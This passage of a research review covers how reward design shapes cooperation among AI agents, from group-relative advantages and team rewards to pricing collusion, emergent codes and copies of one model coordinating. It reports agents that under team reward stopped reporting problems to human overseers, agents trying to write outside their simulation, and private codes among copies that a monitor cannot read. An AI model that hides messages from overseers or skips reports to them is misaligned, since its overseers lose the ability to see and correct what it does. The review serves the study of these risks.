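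The group average can also interfere with this. Suppose one copy on the same task reads the note and gains 0.5. The average rises by 0.075, and the writer's advantage is only +0.025. With two such readers, the writer's advantage is −0.0375, even though the note improved the writer's own score. Readers on other tasks don't affect the writer's baseline, so a note that is useful across many tasks is more likely to survive training than one that gives away the solution to a single task.

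Reinforcement learning can also reward helping if another agent returns the favour before the episode ends. Let $q$ be the probability that helping brings a favour in return, again worth 0.5 points. Against a fixed baseline, the helper gains on average if $0.5q$ exceeds the 0.1 points it loses by helping, so $q$ must be above 0.2. If returning the favour also takes 0.1 points from the agent that returns it, and both agents are in the same group of eight, the helper's expected group-relative advantage is $-0.15 + 0.45q$, which is positive only if $q$ exceeds one third.

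Such an exchange is fragile. An agent that has already received help loses 0.1 points by returning it at the end and gains nothing further. Training therefore makes agents less likely to do the final favour, which lowers $q$ and makes the first favour less worthwhile. The exchange is more stable if agents can't tell which favour is the last, or if they withhold help from agents that never return it. The episodes must also overlap in time, because an agent can't earn reward today by leaving a note for one that starts work tomorrow.

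Training can strengthen helping by mistake. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) point out in *Avalon-M1* that popular policy-gradient methods for language models give every token in an attempt the same advantage. If an agent reads a useful message, posts one of its own and then passes its test, training strengthens both the reading and the posting.

Suppose two of the eight copies open a message board. One only reads and gains 0.5, while the other reads and then posts and gains 0.4. The average score of the eight copies rises by 0.1125, so the first copy's advantage is about +0.39 and the second's is about +0.29. Because the second copy's advantage is positive, training on it makes posting more likely, even though the post lowered its score.

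This mistake tends to correct itself over many batches. Among attempts that read the board, those that also post score 0.1 lower on average, so the model should gradually learn to read without posting. The number of posts can still rise at first if use of the board spreads faster than the habit of posting declines.

The time this correction takes depends mainly on how much a post lowers the agent's score. If attempts pass or fail with even odds, a single score has a standard deviation of 0.5, and it takes about 25 attempts for chance variation in the average to shrink to 0.1, the amount a post subtracts in the example. If a post subtracts only 0.001 points, it takes about 250,000 attempts. A short message at the end of a long episode might well have that small an effect, so training could leave the habit of posting in place for a long time. Zhang adds that when an algorithm spreads credit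 evenly, the effect of any one decision becomes harder to detect as transcripts get longer.

### Why asking and reading should come first

Under individual reward, the recipient's advantage was +0.45 and the helper's was −0.15. Asking for help and reading files that other copies have left should therefore spread before giving help does. Reading can begin even when no copy is trying to help, because agents leave files behind for their own use and a copy that finds a useful one scores higher.

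Asking is riskier, since the question may go unanswered, but the penalty is small. If asking loses the agent 0.01 points and a useful answer gains it 0.5, asking raises its expected reward when more than 2% of questions get a useful answer. Copies may answer the first questions before they have learned to help each other, because developers train language models on a great deal of other material in which the model answers whoever asks.

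Giving help is then the bottleneck for cooperation. If the only training signal is individual reward, volunteered help should appear later than reading and asking, and it should be most common where it takes little effort or is likely to be returned. With a team reward, the helper and the recipient in the example have equal advantages, so a lack of reward need not delay giving. Training records that show when each habit appeared could therefore help distinguish individual from team reward, but they would not be enough on their own, because a model may learn to give help in one kind of training and carry the habit into another.

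### Who receives whose reward in published systems

Developers have published several ways of training language-model agents in groups. In a survey, Zhang labelled 51 works by reward type and found that 15 combined several types, 10 used purely shared rewards and only 4 used purely individual ones. Zhang chose works on multi-agent systems, so these counts don't describe language-model training in general. Zhang also notes that public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describes parallel agents but doesn't disclose whether reinforcement learning trains them to coordinate.

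*WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a lead agent and subagents that share the same weights. The lead agent can use up to ten subagents at a time to research a question, and then writes the final answer as a table of facts. The reward depends mainly on how well the table matches the correct one, with small adjustments for format, tool use and length. The algorithm calculates a team's advantage by comparing its reward with those of other teams on the same question, and gives that advantage to every token from every agent in the team.

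A subagent in this system therefore learns from the lead agent's result. After training, subagents took an average of 6.2 turns, compared with 2.9 for the untrained model, and the lead agent started about twice as many subagents. Two safeguards limit undeserved credit. The algorithm averages over the agents in each team, so a lead agent can't increase its influence on training just by starting more subagents. If the final table has a valid format, the system also discards the transcripts of agents that ran past their limits, so that a failed subagent doesn't get credit for a good answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the shared reward still can't distinguish a badly planned search from a badly executed one.

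*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-GRPO, which rewards the main agent and the sub-agent differently. The main agent's reward is 10% for format and 90% for the correctness of its answer. The sub-agent's reward is 10% for format, 40% for the correctness of the main agent's answer and 50% for another language model's judgement of the sub-agent's work. If the judge's marks run from 0 to 1, a sub-agent that does its part perfectly gets 1.0 when the main agent answers correctly and 0.6 when it doesn't.

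Hong and colleagues chose these reward weights as a compromise. Too much weight on the final answer penalises good sub-agents for the main agent's mistakes, while too much on the judge's marks encourages work that looks good but doesn't help. Part of the sub-agent's reward thus depends directly on another agent's success. The two agents are not strictly copies, because they start from the same model but the method trains separate parameters for each role.

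The Chinese company Moonshot avoided this kind of credit altogether. *Kimi K2.5 (2026)* describes its method, Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), which trains only the orchestrator, the agent that hands out the work. The subagents run on frozen earlier versions of the model, and the algorithm treats their reports as part of the environment. The orchestrator's reward is

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

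where $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures the quality of the final solution, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards starting subagents and $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards subtasks that reach completion. The second term stops the orchestrator from collecting the first by starting subagents with nothing useful to do. During training the developers reduce $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, leaving only the quality of the solution. The Kimi team chose this design partly because a correct final answer doesn't show that every subagent did its job well. PARL teaches the orchestrator to delegate, but no subagent learns from the orchestrator's success.

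Zarov and colleagues came closest to a true team reward. They trained up to nine agents that shared one set of weights, with a chief executive that hired specialists and a message board where they all talked. The system added up all the agents' rewards and gave every token in the organisation the same advantage, without estimating what each agent contributed. As training progressed, agents reasoned more about one another and offered more help. In two of three test scenarios, they also became less likely to report problems to human overseers. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded such reports, but they did not isolate the cause.

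Unlike the subagents in WideSeek-R1, an agent that submits its own answer can lose points by helping another agent, but a team reward can make helping worthwhile despite the loss. Suppose five agents each submit an answer, and each receives one point for every correct answer in the group. If all five answers are right, each agent gets 5 points. If only three are right, each agent gets 3, including the two that were wrong.

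A team reward favours sacrifice mainly on tasks that agents rarely solve alone. If each of the five agents has a 20% chance of success, the group averages 1 correct answer. Suppose one agent ruins its own attempt to test a risky method, and what it learns raises the others' chances to 60%. The group now averages 2.4 correct answers, so the agent that failed receives an average of 2.4 points instead of 1. With individual reward, its average would have dropped from 0.2 to 0. If each agent already had a 90% chance, the group would average 4.5 correct answers, and no sacrifice could help because the remaining four can't produce more than 4. This link to task difficulty is one reason some observers suspect that a team reward led to the self-risking experiments of July 2026.

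## Experiments on cooperation among small reinforcement learning agents

Before language models could work as agents, researchers studied cooperation in much smaller programs that learned to play simple games. These agents start with no habits, and the experimenter can change their reward rule while keeping the rest of the game the same. If cooperation then appears or disappears, the change in the rule is the likely cause.

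### Gathering and Wolfpack

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses once between cooperating and defecting. Outside such puzzles, cooperation usually takes many steps, and an agent has to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. To capture this, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced two small video games, built at DeepMind, in which cooperating and defecting were patterns of behaviour rather than single choices.

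Let $R$ be each player's average score when both cooperate and $P$ when both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets $S$ and the defector $T$. The game is a social dilemma if

$$R>P, \qquad R>S, \qquad 2R>T+S, \qquad \text{and either } T>R \text{ or } P>S$$

The first three conditions make mutual cooperation better than mutual defection, being exploited, or taking turns exploiting each other. The last gives agents a motive to defect, which is greed if $T>R$ and fear if $P>S$. Leibo and colleagues measured the four scores by training peaceful and aggressive agents and having them play each other.

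In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth one point each. Either can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. Firing earns no points, but removing the other agent leaves the shooter alone with the apples. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, each wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are that close.

The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Each agent had its own network, sharing no weights with the other, and learned from its own reward. In Gathering, the agents fired at each other often when apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less when apples were plentiful. The wolves hunted together more when a joint catch paid more. Sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited for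 the other. The waiting wolf also got the larger reward this way, so what looks like helping could be self-interested.

Larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, while in Wolfpack, hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. Larger networks therefore tended to adopt whichever profitable strategy was more complicated, so the result gives no general reason to expect more capable models to be more or less cooperative.

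Researchers still use these games, and *SocialJax* (2025) is a recent test suite for them.

### Evolving a motive to cooperate

Selection can favour helping where individual learning does not. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) combined selection with individual learning in two five-player games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the field to clean a polluted water supply, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so if agents quickly pick them all, none grow back.

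Each agent learned from the apples it collected plus an internal reward. A network with two hidden units calculated this internal reward from how much every player had recently earned. Over a longer period, an evolutionary process copied and mutated the more successful reward networks. The population had 50 agents, which played in groups of five in games of 1,000 steps.

| Who plays together | Motive network | Cleanup | Harvest |
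|---|---|---|---|
| Random players | None | Total score near 0 | Total score near 400 |
| Random players | One for each agent | No better | Moderately better |
| Players of similar cooperativeness | None | No better | No better |
| Players of similar cooperativeness | One for each agent | High | High |
| Random players | One for the whole group | High | High |

Wang and colleagues compare grouping agents by cooperativeness to a green-beard gene, because help then goes mainly to other helpers. Grouping failed without a motive network, presumably because the agents were still rewarded for staying among the apples as they learned. A motive network changed what each agent learned, and selection could preserve it.

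The setup in the last row of the table needed no such grouping, because all five players in a game used the same motive network and networks were selected by the group's total score. A network that made one agent clean for the others' benefit therefore got credit for the apples they collected. In Cleanup, the evolved motive was close to a simple liking for other players' rewards. In Harvest, it was more complicated, perhaps because agents also had to stop others from taking too many apples.

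The agents had separate policy networks, although selection sometimes copied a successful agent's weights into another. They also had perfect information about one another's rewards, which agents on separate tasks would normally lack. Wang and colleagues scored groups to encourage cooperation, but a developer could apply similar pressure unintentionally by repeatedly keeping whichever training recipe made a group of agents perform best.

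### Rewards that depend on shared genes

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, put relatedness directly into the reward. They gave each agent a genotype, a short list of numbers that had no effect on its abilities. An agent's reward was its own payoff plus every other agent's payoff, weighted by the share of genes they had in common:

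$$r_i^* = r_i + \sum_{j\neq i} h_{ij}\,r_j$$

Two agents with genotypes 1111 and 1110 share three of their four genes, so $h$ is 0.75 and each receives three quarters of the other's payoff on top of its own.

In the first experiment, 64 agents, one for each possible genotype of six zeros and ones, played prisoner's dilemmas against one another. Cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by $c$ and raised its partner's by $b$. Agents could recognise individual opponents but could not see their genotypes. They learned to cooperate with an opponent when $hb$ exceeded $c$. When each agent was rewarded only for its own payoff, they all defected.

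The match with Hamilton's rule that Rosseau and colleagues report follows from the reward they used. Cooperating changes an agent's reward by $hb-c$, so an agent that learns to maximise its reward will cooperate when that number is positive. The experiment confirms that the agents learned what the reward favoured, but it doesn't show that agents would learn to help relatives if the reward left relatives out.

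The similarity $h$ also differs from Hamilton's relatedness, which compares a partner with the population average. Two random genotypes in this experiment share about half their genes, so their $h$ is about 0.5 while their relatedness is about zero. Agents that share four genes out of six have an $h$ of 0.67 but a relatedness of about 0.33. If helping gives the recipient twice what the helper loses, these agents cooperate, although Hamilton's rule predicts they won't.

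In a second experiment, agents could not recognise their opponents, so each agent had to treat all of them alike. There were eight communities, each containing eight agents with identical genotypes. Cooperation became more common as links between communities became rarer and as the benefit of cooperating grew relative to its cost. Some animals similarly help whoever is nearby because most of their neighbours are kin. Agents also cooperated to some extent when they were rewarded individually, but less.

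Every agent in both experiments kept its own table of estimates, so none shared weights. For larger worlds, Rosseau and colleagues suggest one network that receives each agent's genotype as an input. These agents would share all their weights but could still learn to fight each other, because their genotypes and rewards would differ.

### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five used the same network weights for every hero on its team in Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes five replicas of a network with about 159 million parameters, each controlling one hero. Each replica had its own memory and an extra input that identified its hero. In April 2019 the system beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none.

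The developers gave some rewards to the whole team, such as 5 points for winning, and others to one hero, such as −1 for dying. A setting called team spirit, $\tau$, controlled how far the heroes shared the individual rewards:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the hero's own reward and $\bar\rho$ is the average over its team. At $\tau=0$ each hero receives only its own reward, and at $\tau=1$ all five receive the team average.

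Suppose a hero gives up $c$ points so that a teammate gains $b$. Its own reward changes by $-(1-\tau)c+\tau(b-c)/5$, which is positive when

$$\frac{\tau}{5-4\tau}\,b>c$$

The fraction takes the place of relatedness in Hamilton's rule. When $\tau$ is 0.3, the fraction is about 0.08, so helping is worthwhile only if the benefit is almost 13 times what the helper gives up. When $\tau$ is 0.8, the fraction is 0.44, and a benefit of 2.25 times what the helper gives up is enough. When $\tau$ is 1, any help that raises the team's total is worthwhile.

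OpenAI wanted to end training with full team spirit but started at 0.3, because an agent learns slowly when its reward depends mostly on what four others did. In a small comparison, a team spirit of 0 worked best at the very start, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. Berner and colleagues expected 1 to be best late in training but did not test this. The main run raised team spirit to 1, and a later run that raised it only to 0.8 reached the same level of play.

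The developers intended this cooperation, but not every form it took. At one stage all five heroes tended to move together along a single path, which brought quick rewards but gave up resources elsewhere on the map. In response, the developers assigned heroes to paths at random and penalised them for leaving, although a later test suggested this made little difference. Methods such as WideSeek-R1 have since applied team rewards to language-model agents that share weights.

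### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Economists have found that individual reward can produce cooperation that nobody designed. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market with two sellers of similar products, each run by a Q-learning program. In every period, each program chose one of 15 prices based only on the two prices from the previous period. Each program's reward was its own profit. The programs shared no weights, since each had its own table of 3,375 estimates, and they could not communicate.

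The experimenters measured the result by the profit gain

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit after learning, $\pi^N$ the profit under ordinary competition and $\pi^M$ the profit if the two sellers acted as a monopoly. Over a grid of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, the gain ranged from 70% to 90%.

High prices alone do not prove cooperation, because the programs might not have learned that a lower price would earn them more. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The second program responded by cutting its own price, and both prices then rose back, usually within five to seven periods. For example, when the starting price was 1.78, the second program cut its price by about 13%. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the first program's profits once the second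 program's response was included.

Most of the gain also disappeared when punishment could not work. Programs that gave little weight to future profits had a gain of only 16%, and the coarse set of prices could account for up to 12 percentage points of that. Programs without memory did only slightly better than the coarse prices alone would explain. Giving more weight to the future had the opposite effect in Gathering, where it made agents fire more often, because removing a rival brought more reward later.

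Keeping prices high benefits a seller's rival, but this is closer to reciprocity than to helping, because each seller gains from its own restraint over time. Customers pay the higher prices without having agreed to the arrangement, so it counts as collusion, but the programs are not acting against an overseer or hiding anything from one.

### Learning time and sensitivity to settings

One objection is that the programs learn too slowly to matter. At typical settings they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or roughly eight years at five minutes per period. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise much earlier and that firms can train their programs in simulation first. To test the second point, they paired trained programs with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. This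 suggests that much of what each program had learned was specific to its partner. Copies of one model may have less trouble when first paired, because they have all learned the same behavior.

Critics also doubt that the result would hold with other settings or algorithms. Calvano and colleagues had tested many variations, but all of them used Q-learning. The gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. It fell below 60% when a competitor entered and left at random, and punishments became mild in that case.

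In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) report that later studies found that collusion depended on exploration, market structure and whether rivals used the same algorithm. The team also ran seven other learning algorithms against one another in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. UCB kept prices near the maximum when it played itself, but 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB ended near the competitive price after ten million periods. PPO, the policy-gradient method used to train OpenAI Five, moved towards competitive prices even in a market with differing products. Agents rewarded individually can therefore learn to collude, but the result for Q-learning does not extend to reinforcement learning in general.

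### Language models that set prices

Language models can reach high prices without any training in the market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues, who say they ran the first experiments on whether language-model sellers collude without being told to. Bichler and colleagues report that such sellers kept prices above the competitive level, and then tested how much this depends on the set-up.

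In one arrangement, the model received the full recent history, including its rival's prices, and set one price each period. Two such sellers kept prices high even in the market where the cheapest seller gets every sale. In another, the model received only a summary of past results every 25 periods and output a probability for each price. Two such sellers gradually moved towards competition. Some mixed pairs entered a cycle in which one seller kept its price high and the other regularly undercut it, though both still charged more than cost. A developer could therefore create or remove the problem by changing the model's input and output format, without changing its weights.

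Sellers can coordinate on more than prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models with lasting memory divided several product markets between them without communicating.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most pricing studies use identical or nearly identical agents. In its model of competition, a seller that is less patient than its rival has more to gain from undercutting, so these studies may exaggerate the risk of collusion in markets where firms use different models. They are a better guide to copies of the same model, which would tend to be equally patient if they had the same instructions.

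### What carries over to large pretrained models

Experiments on small agents are good evidence of whether a reward encourages or discourages a behavior. Large models learn from rewards by similar updates, so rewarding an agent only for its own apples should discourage unrewarded cleaning in both. Experiments on large models are needed to measure how strong this effect is and whether it overcomes what the model already does.

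A small agent's first actions are random, so its later cooperation must come from its training in the game. A large model's training text already covers teamwork, bargaining and cartels, and its developers have also trained it to answer requests. The language-model sellers had no training in pricing, yet some kept prices high. Cooperation by a large model is therefore much weaker evidence about the effects of its reward rule than the same behaviour in a small agent.

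The experiments also leave the effect of shared weights largely untested. Only OpenAI Five used copies of one network, and its developers deliberately rewarded teamwork. None of the five studies compared shared with separate weights under the same reward. Running Cleanup with five separate networks, and then with five copies of one network under the same reward, would test the effect directly and take fairly little compute.

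These agents also had limited ways to exchange information. OpenAI Five's network pooled some of its internal values across the five heroes, but the agents in the other four studies could only watch one another's moves or results. They could not ask for help, explain a discovery or leave instructions for an agent they would never meet.

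## Experiments on agents that learn to communicate

In research on emergent communication, experimenters give agents a channel for messages but assign no meaning to the symbols agents can send. Training determines whether the agents use the channel and what the symbols come to mean. Because these agents start without a language, the experiments show what agents need before they can inform one another. Language models can already use English, which removes some but not all of the obstacles to communication.

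### How a symbol acquires a meaning

The philosopher David Lewis described the basic speaker-and-listener game in 1969. In a simple example, a speaker sees a light that is equally likely to be red or blue and sends either a triangle or a circle. A listener sees only the symbol and guesses the colour. Both agents get one point if the guess is right.

Before training, the speaker picks symbols and the listener guesses colours at random, so they succeed half the time. Chance soon makes their behaviour slightly uneven. Suppose that, over 100 lights of each colour, the speaker sends a triangle for 60 red lights and 50 blue ones. A listener that guesses red after a triangle is right 60 times out of 110, or about 55% of the time, so training strengthens that guess. The speaker sends a circle for the other 40 red lights and 50 blue ones, so training also strengthens guessing blue after a circle.

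Suppose the listener now guesses red after 70% of triangles and blue after 70% of circles. When the light is red, a triangle earns the speaker 0.7 points on average and a circle only 0.3. When the light is blue, a circle earns more. Training therefore makes the speaker more consistent, which makes the listener's guesses more accurate, and eventually a triangle means red. If the speaker had happened to favor the opposite pairing at the start, a triangle would mean blue, and the agents would score just as well.

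The agents learn to communicate only because both are rewarded when the listener succeeds. If only the listener were rewarded, the speaker's reward would not depend on which symbol it sent, so training would not make its symbols more informative.

### Learning a code under team reward

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) trained agents on a riddle about prisoners in isolated cells. Each day the warden takes one prisoner, chosen at random, to a room with a light bulb, the prisoners' only means of communication. The prisoner can switch the bulb on or off, and can also announce that everybody has now been in the room. All the agents got 1 point if the announcement was true, −1 if it was false and 0 if nobody made one in time.

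With three agents, every training method found the best strategy within 5,000 episodes. After the second day, a visitor needed to know only whether one or two prisoners had been in the room before, and the agents learned to record this with the switch's two positions.

Foerster and colleagues also compared shared with separate weights under the same reward, which the experiments on Gathering, Cleanup and pricing did not do. Agents that shared weights learned faster. With four agents, agents with separate weights that learned their messages by trial and error did no better than agents that could not communicate. Agents with separate weights must each learn the same code, whereas an update to shared weights changes how every agent sends and reads messages. The result shows that sharing weights helps agents learn a code, but not that it makes them more willing to help each other, since the team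 reward already made informing others worthwhile.

Agents that learn by trial and error have trouble starting to communicate even when they share weights. In another task, each agent saw a handwritten digit and had to guess its partner's digit after receiving four one-bit messages. Trial and error failed, but the agents learned a binary code for the ten digits when training used the receiver's errors to correct the sender's network directly. Using a simplified game, Foerster and colleagues trace the difficulty to the start of learning, when the receiver doesn't yet respond to messages consistently and every message therefore earns the same reward on average. Reinforcement learning for language-model agents also normally works by trial and error, so it would probably have trouble producing a code from nothing.

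In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017), agents developed something closer to a language. They moved around a flat simulated world with coloured landmarks. Each had a private goal, such as getting the blue agent to go to the red landmark, and could send up to 20 different symbols. All the agents used the same policy, and each received the sum of everyone's rewards. On test problems, the average reward was −0.392 with communication and −0.920 without it (closer to zero is better).

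The agents developed separate symbols for actions, landmarks and one another, and combined them into messages such as "go to, red, blue agent". They usually sent the action first, because the recipient could start moving before it learned the destination. When there was only one landmark, they developed no symbol for it. But Mordatch and Abbeel encouraged this structured language by penalising large vocabularies and rewarding agents for predicting one another's goals.

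The experimenters then switched the symbols off but let the agents see one another. One agent would look at a landmark, and its partner would go there. If agents could not see where others were looking, the one with the goal went to the landmark itself to guide its partner. If the partner could not see that agent at all, the agent pushed it. Agents rewarded for joint success still coordinated without the symbols, as long as one agent's actions could affect another.

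### Negotiators with separate interests

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues gave two agents a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries to divide. Each type of item was worth between 0 and 10 points to each agent, and neither knew the other's values. They took turns negotiating for up to ten rounds, and if they failed to agree, neither got anything. In some versions they could see each other's proposed divisions, which were binding if accepted. In others they could send only strings of symbols, which had no fixed meaning and were not binding.

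| Reward | No channel | Symbols only |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Sum of both agents' | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The numbers are shares of the best possible joint score. Self-interested agents gained nothing from the symbols and mostly repeated a single one. Agents with a team reward used the symbols to communicate. A separate program could identify the second agent's private values from their messages 81% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, but the first agent's only 26% of the time. The second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener, without being assigned these roles.

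Team reward raised the score from 0.77 to 0.95 even when the agents could not communicate, and the symbols then added only another 0.04. Self-interested agents could still exchange information by bargaining through binding proposals. Cao and colleagues suspect that their agents might have learned to use symbols honestly if they had met repeatedly and could remember earlier deals. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) cites a similar failure of non-binding messages among self-interested agents in social dilemmas.

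### Signalling without listening

A message can carry information that nobody uses. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, use "positive signalling" for messages that depend on what the sender sees or does, and "positive listening" for messages that change what the recipient does. To measure signalling, they calculated how much a message $m$ revealed about the sender's next action $a$:

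$$SC=\sum_{a,m}p(a,m)\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

Two agents with individual rewards played games in which each chose one of two actions, with new random payoffs every round. A measure of how closely an agent's messages were related to its own actions, which is zero if they are unrelated, was 0.202, so the agents seemed to be announcing their moves. The experimenters then trained agents whose messages they replaced with random ones before delivery. The measure was still 0.198, although the agents' original messages never reached the other player and could not have influenced it.

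The message reflected the action by accident, because the same layers of each agent's network produced both. With separate networks, the measure fell to 0.028. When Lowe and colleagues changed a message and watched the recipient, its choice stayed practically the same in 89% of these games and in 99.9% of larger games with eight actions.

An informative log is not enough to show that one copy of a model helped another. A better test is to remove or alter a message and see whether the recipient acts differently. Lowe and colleagues warn that deleting messages can also mislead, because an unfamiliar blank input may disrupt a network that was ignoring the content.

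### Why strangers can't follow a code that copies share

An agent that trains with copies of itself can adopt any code, however odd, because its partners always adopt it too. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers. Nine levers pay 1 point and one pays 0.9, but only if both players choose the same lever. Copies that train together settle on one of the nine and always score 1. Two agents from separate training runs will probably have settled on different levers, so on average they score about 0.11. They would do better to choose the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one they can both single out.

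The same thing happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They can give each other a limited set of hints about the cards' colours or numbers, and the highest possible score is 25. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods and then paired agents from different runs.

| Training method | With training partner | With a new partner |
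|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this to mean "play your second card". Other-play discourages such codes by shuffling the names of the colours separately for each player during training. In symbols, it looks for the policy

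$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected score, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies and $\phi$ is a random relabelling. A code that depends on which colour is which then fails in training. The agents could still agree that a hint about any colour at all meant a particular move, and some did.

Self-play does not always produce a code this private. Another self-play agent, which the team chose for its performance with other agents, scored 20.99 with partners that differed only in the random start of their training. But it averaged 9.15 with people, while the best other-play agent averaged 15.75. Private codes can also raise the scores of agents that share them. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in a three-player version of the game, agents trained to avoid conventions scored 20.52 among themselves and 20.41 with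 agents they had not trained with, while other-play agents scored 23.98 and 17.36. Training that rewards only the score among copies gives no incentive to give up those three extra points.

Copies of a deployed model are like agents that trained together, because every copy can use any convention in their shared weights from its first message. An overseer, or a different model acting as a monitor, is like an agent that trained separately.

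### Language models that coin their own terms

Copies of a language model can understand each other's questions in English at once, so they don't have to discover that a symbol can mean something. They can also agree on new terms by reading earlier messages, without any change to their weights. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) concludes that the design of the agents' memory drives the emergence of a language among them. Memory can thus partly replace the training that older agents relied on to develop a language.

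Agents have also invented expressions when experimenters neither told them to nor rewarded them for it. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes Emergence World, an experiment that followed eight small populations of agents for days or weeks. Agents in one population called outside reviewers "cold hands". Elsewhere, agents wrote "the ledger remembers" to warn that an agent's record could be held against it.

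*AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026) traced new names through 2.56 million messages by 44,845 agents or accounts in eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. Few of the names became shared. Agents were more likely to adopt a name they had been exposed to, and in the towns and on the social network, shorter names spread more. The names that spread across a town within hours were mostly for tools and proposals, and agents in one town produced a burst of them when they tried to write outside their simulation. In follow-up experiments, separate populations settled on different names for the same things, much as separately trained Hanabi players had settled on different conventions.

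Other experiments pressure agents to be brief. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a test platform that includes a game about a sick alien. A stranger at the scene can see the alien's symptoms, but only a doctor on the phone knows alien medicine. The alien gets worse while they talk, so they benefit from shortening their messages over repeated rounds. The researchers report that agents under pressure developed their own language in another GlossoGen game, which involves spotting differences.

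Models do not automatically learn to communicate briefly, however. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), language models became much better at forming conventions in a repeated picture-description game only after training on human conversations. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trained models in simulated games with one another. When rewarded for both success and short messages, the models learned to use fewer words with people, but rewarding short messages alone made communication worse. Some of the most compact codes come from explicit requests. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models developed language variants when prompted to, and these may be more efficient than ordinary language.

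### Which conditions remain, and who can read the messages

Language models therefore need neither a team reward nor joint training to begin exchanging meaningful messages. The agents in Emergence World did so without either, and *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) reports that agents built on the most advanced models communicate voluntarily, which it likens to how people learn from one another. Cao's self-interested negotiators did not begin exchanging meaningful messages, because their symbols had no meaning at the start. Reward still affects later communication, since training on individual scores should gradually discourage posts that lower the sender's own score. The recipient must also be able to see the message and have some use for it.

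People can usually read these messages with some effort. "Cold hands" is ordinary English with a local meaning, which a reader can work out from earlier messages. The shorthand on the July 2026 message board was similar. But teams of GlossoGen's agents can stop using English altogether, according to *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), a news report on the platform. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out that some systems let agents pass one another the internal data a model computes as it reads, instead of text. This data carries more information, but a bystander can't read it.

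Reinforcement learning could also make written messages harder to follow. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) warns that agents trained to cooperate can develop codes that work almost perfectly but make little sense to people, even if the agents start with natural language. While a convention exists only in the agents' messages, a new copy has to learn it from the log, and an overseer with the same log can learn it too. If training then builds the convention into the weights, new copies will know it from the start, and agents will no longer need to explain it in their messages.

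## Laboratory tests of language models paired with copies or peers

Copies of a language model can communicate without special training, but they won't necessarily help each other. Researchers have tested this by pairing models with copies, with other models, and with agents that exist only in a description. Many of these tests change what the model is told about its partner without changing the partner.

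### Telling a model that it is playing itself

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had language models play a repeated public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and the players split it equally. If a player contributes $C$ points and the two together contribute $T$, that player earns

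$$(10-C)+\frac{1.6\,T}{2}$$

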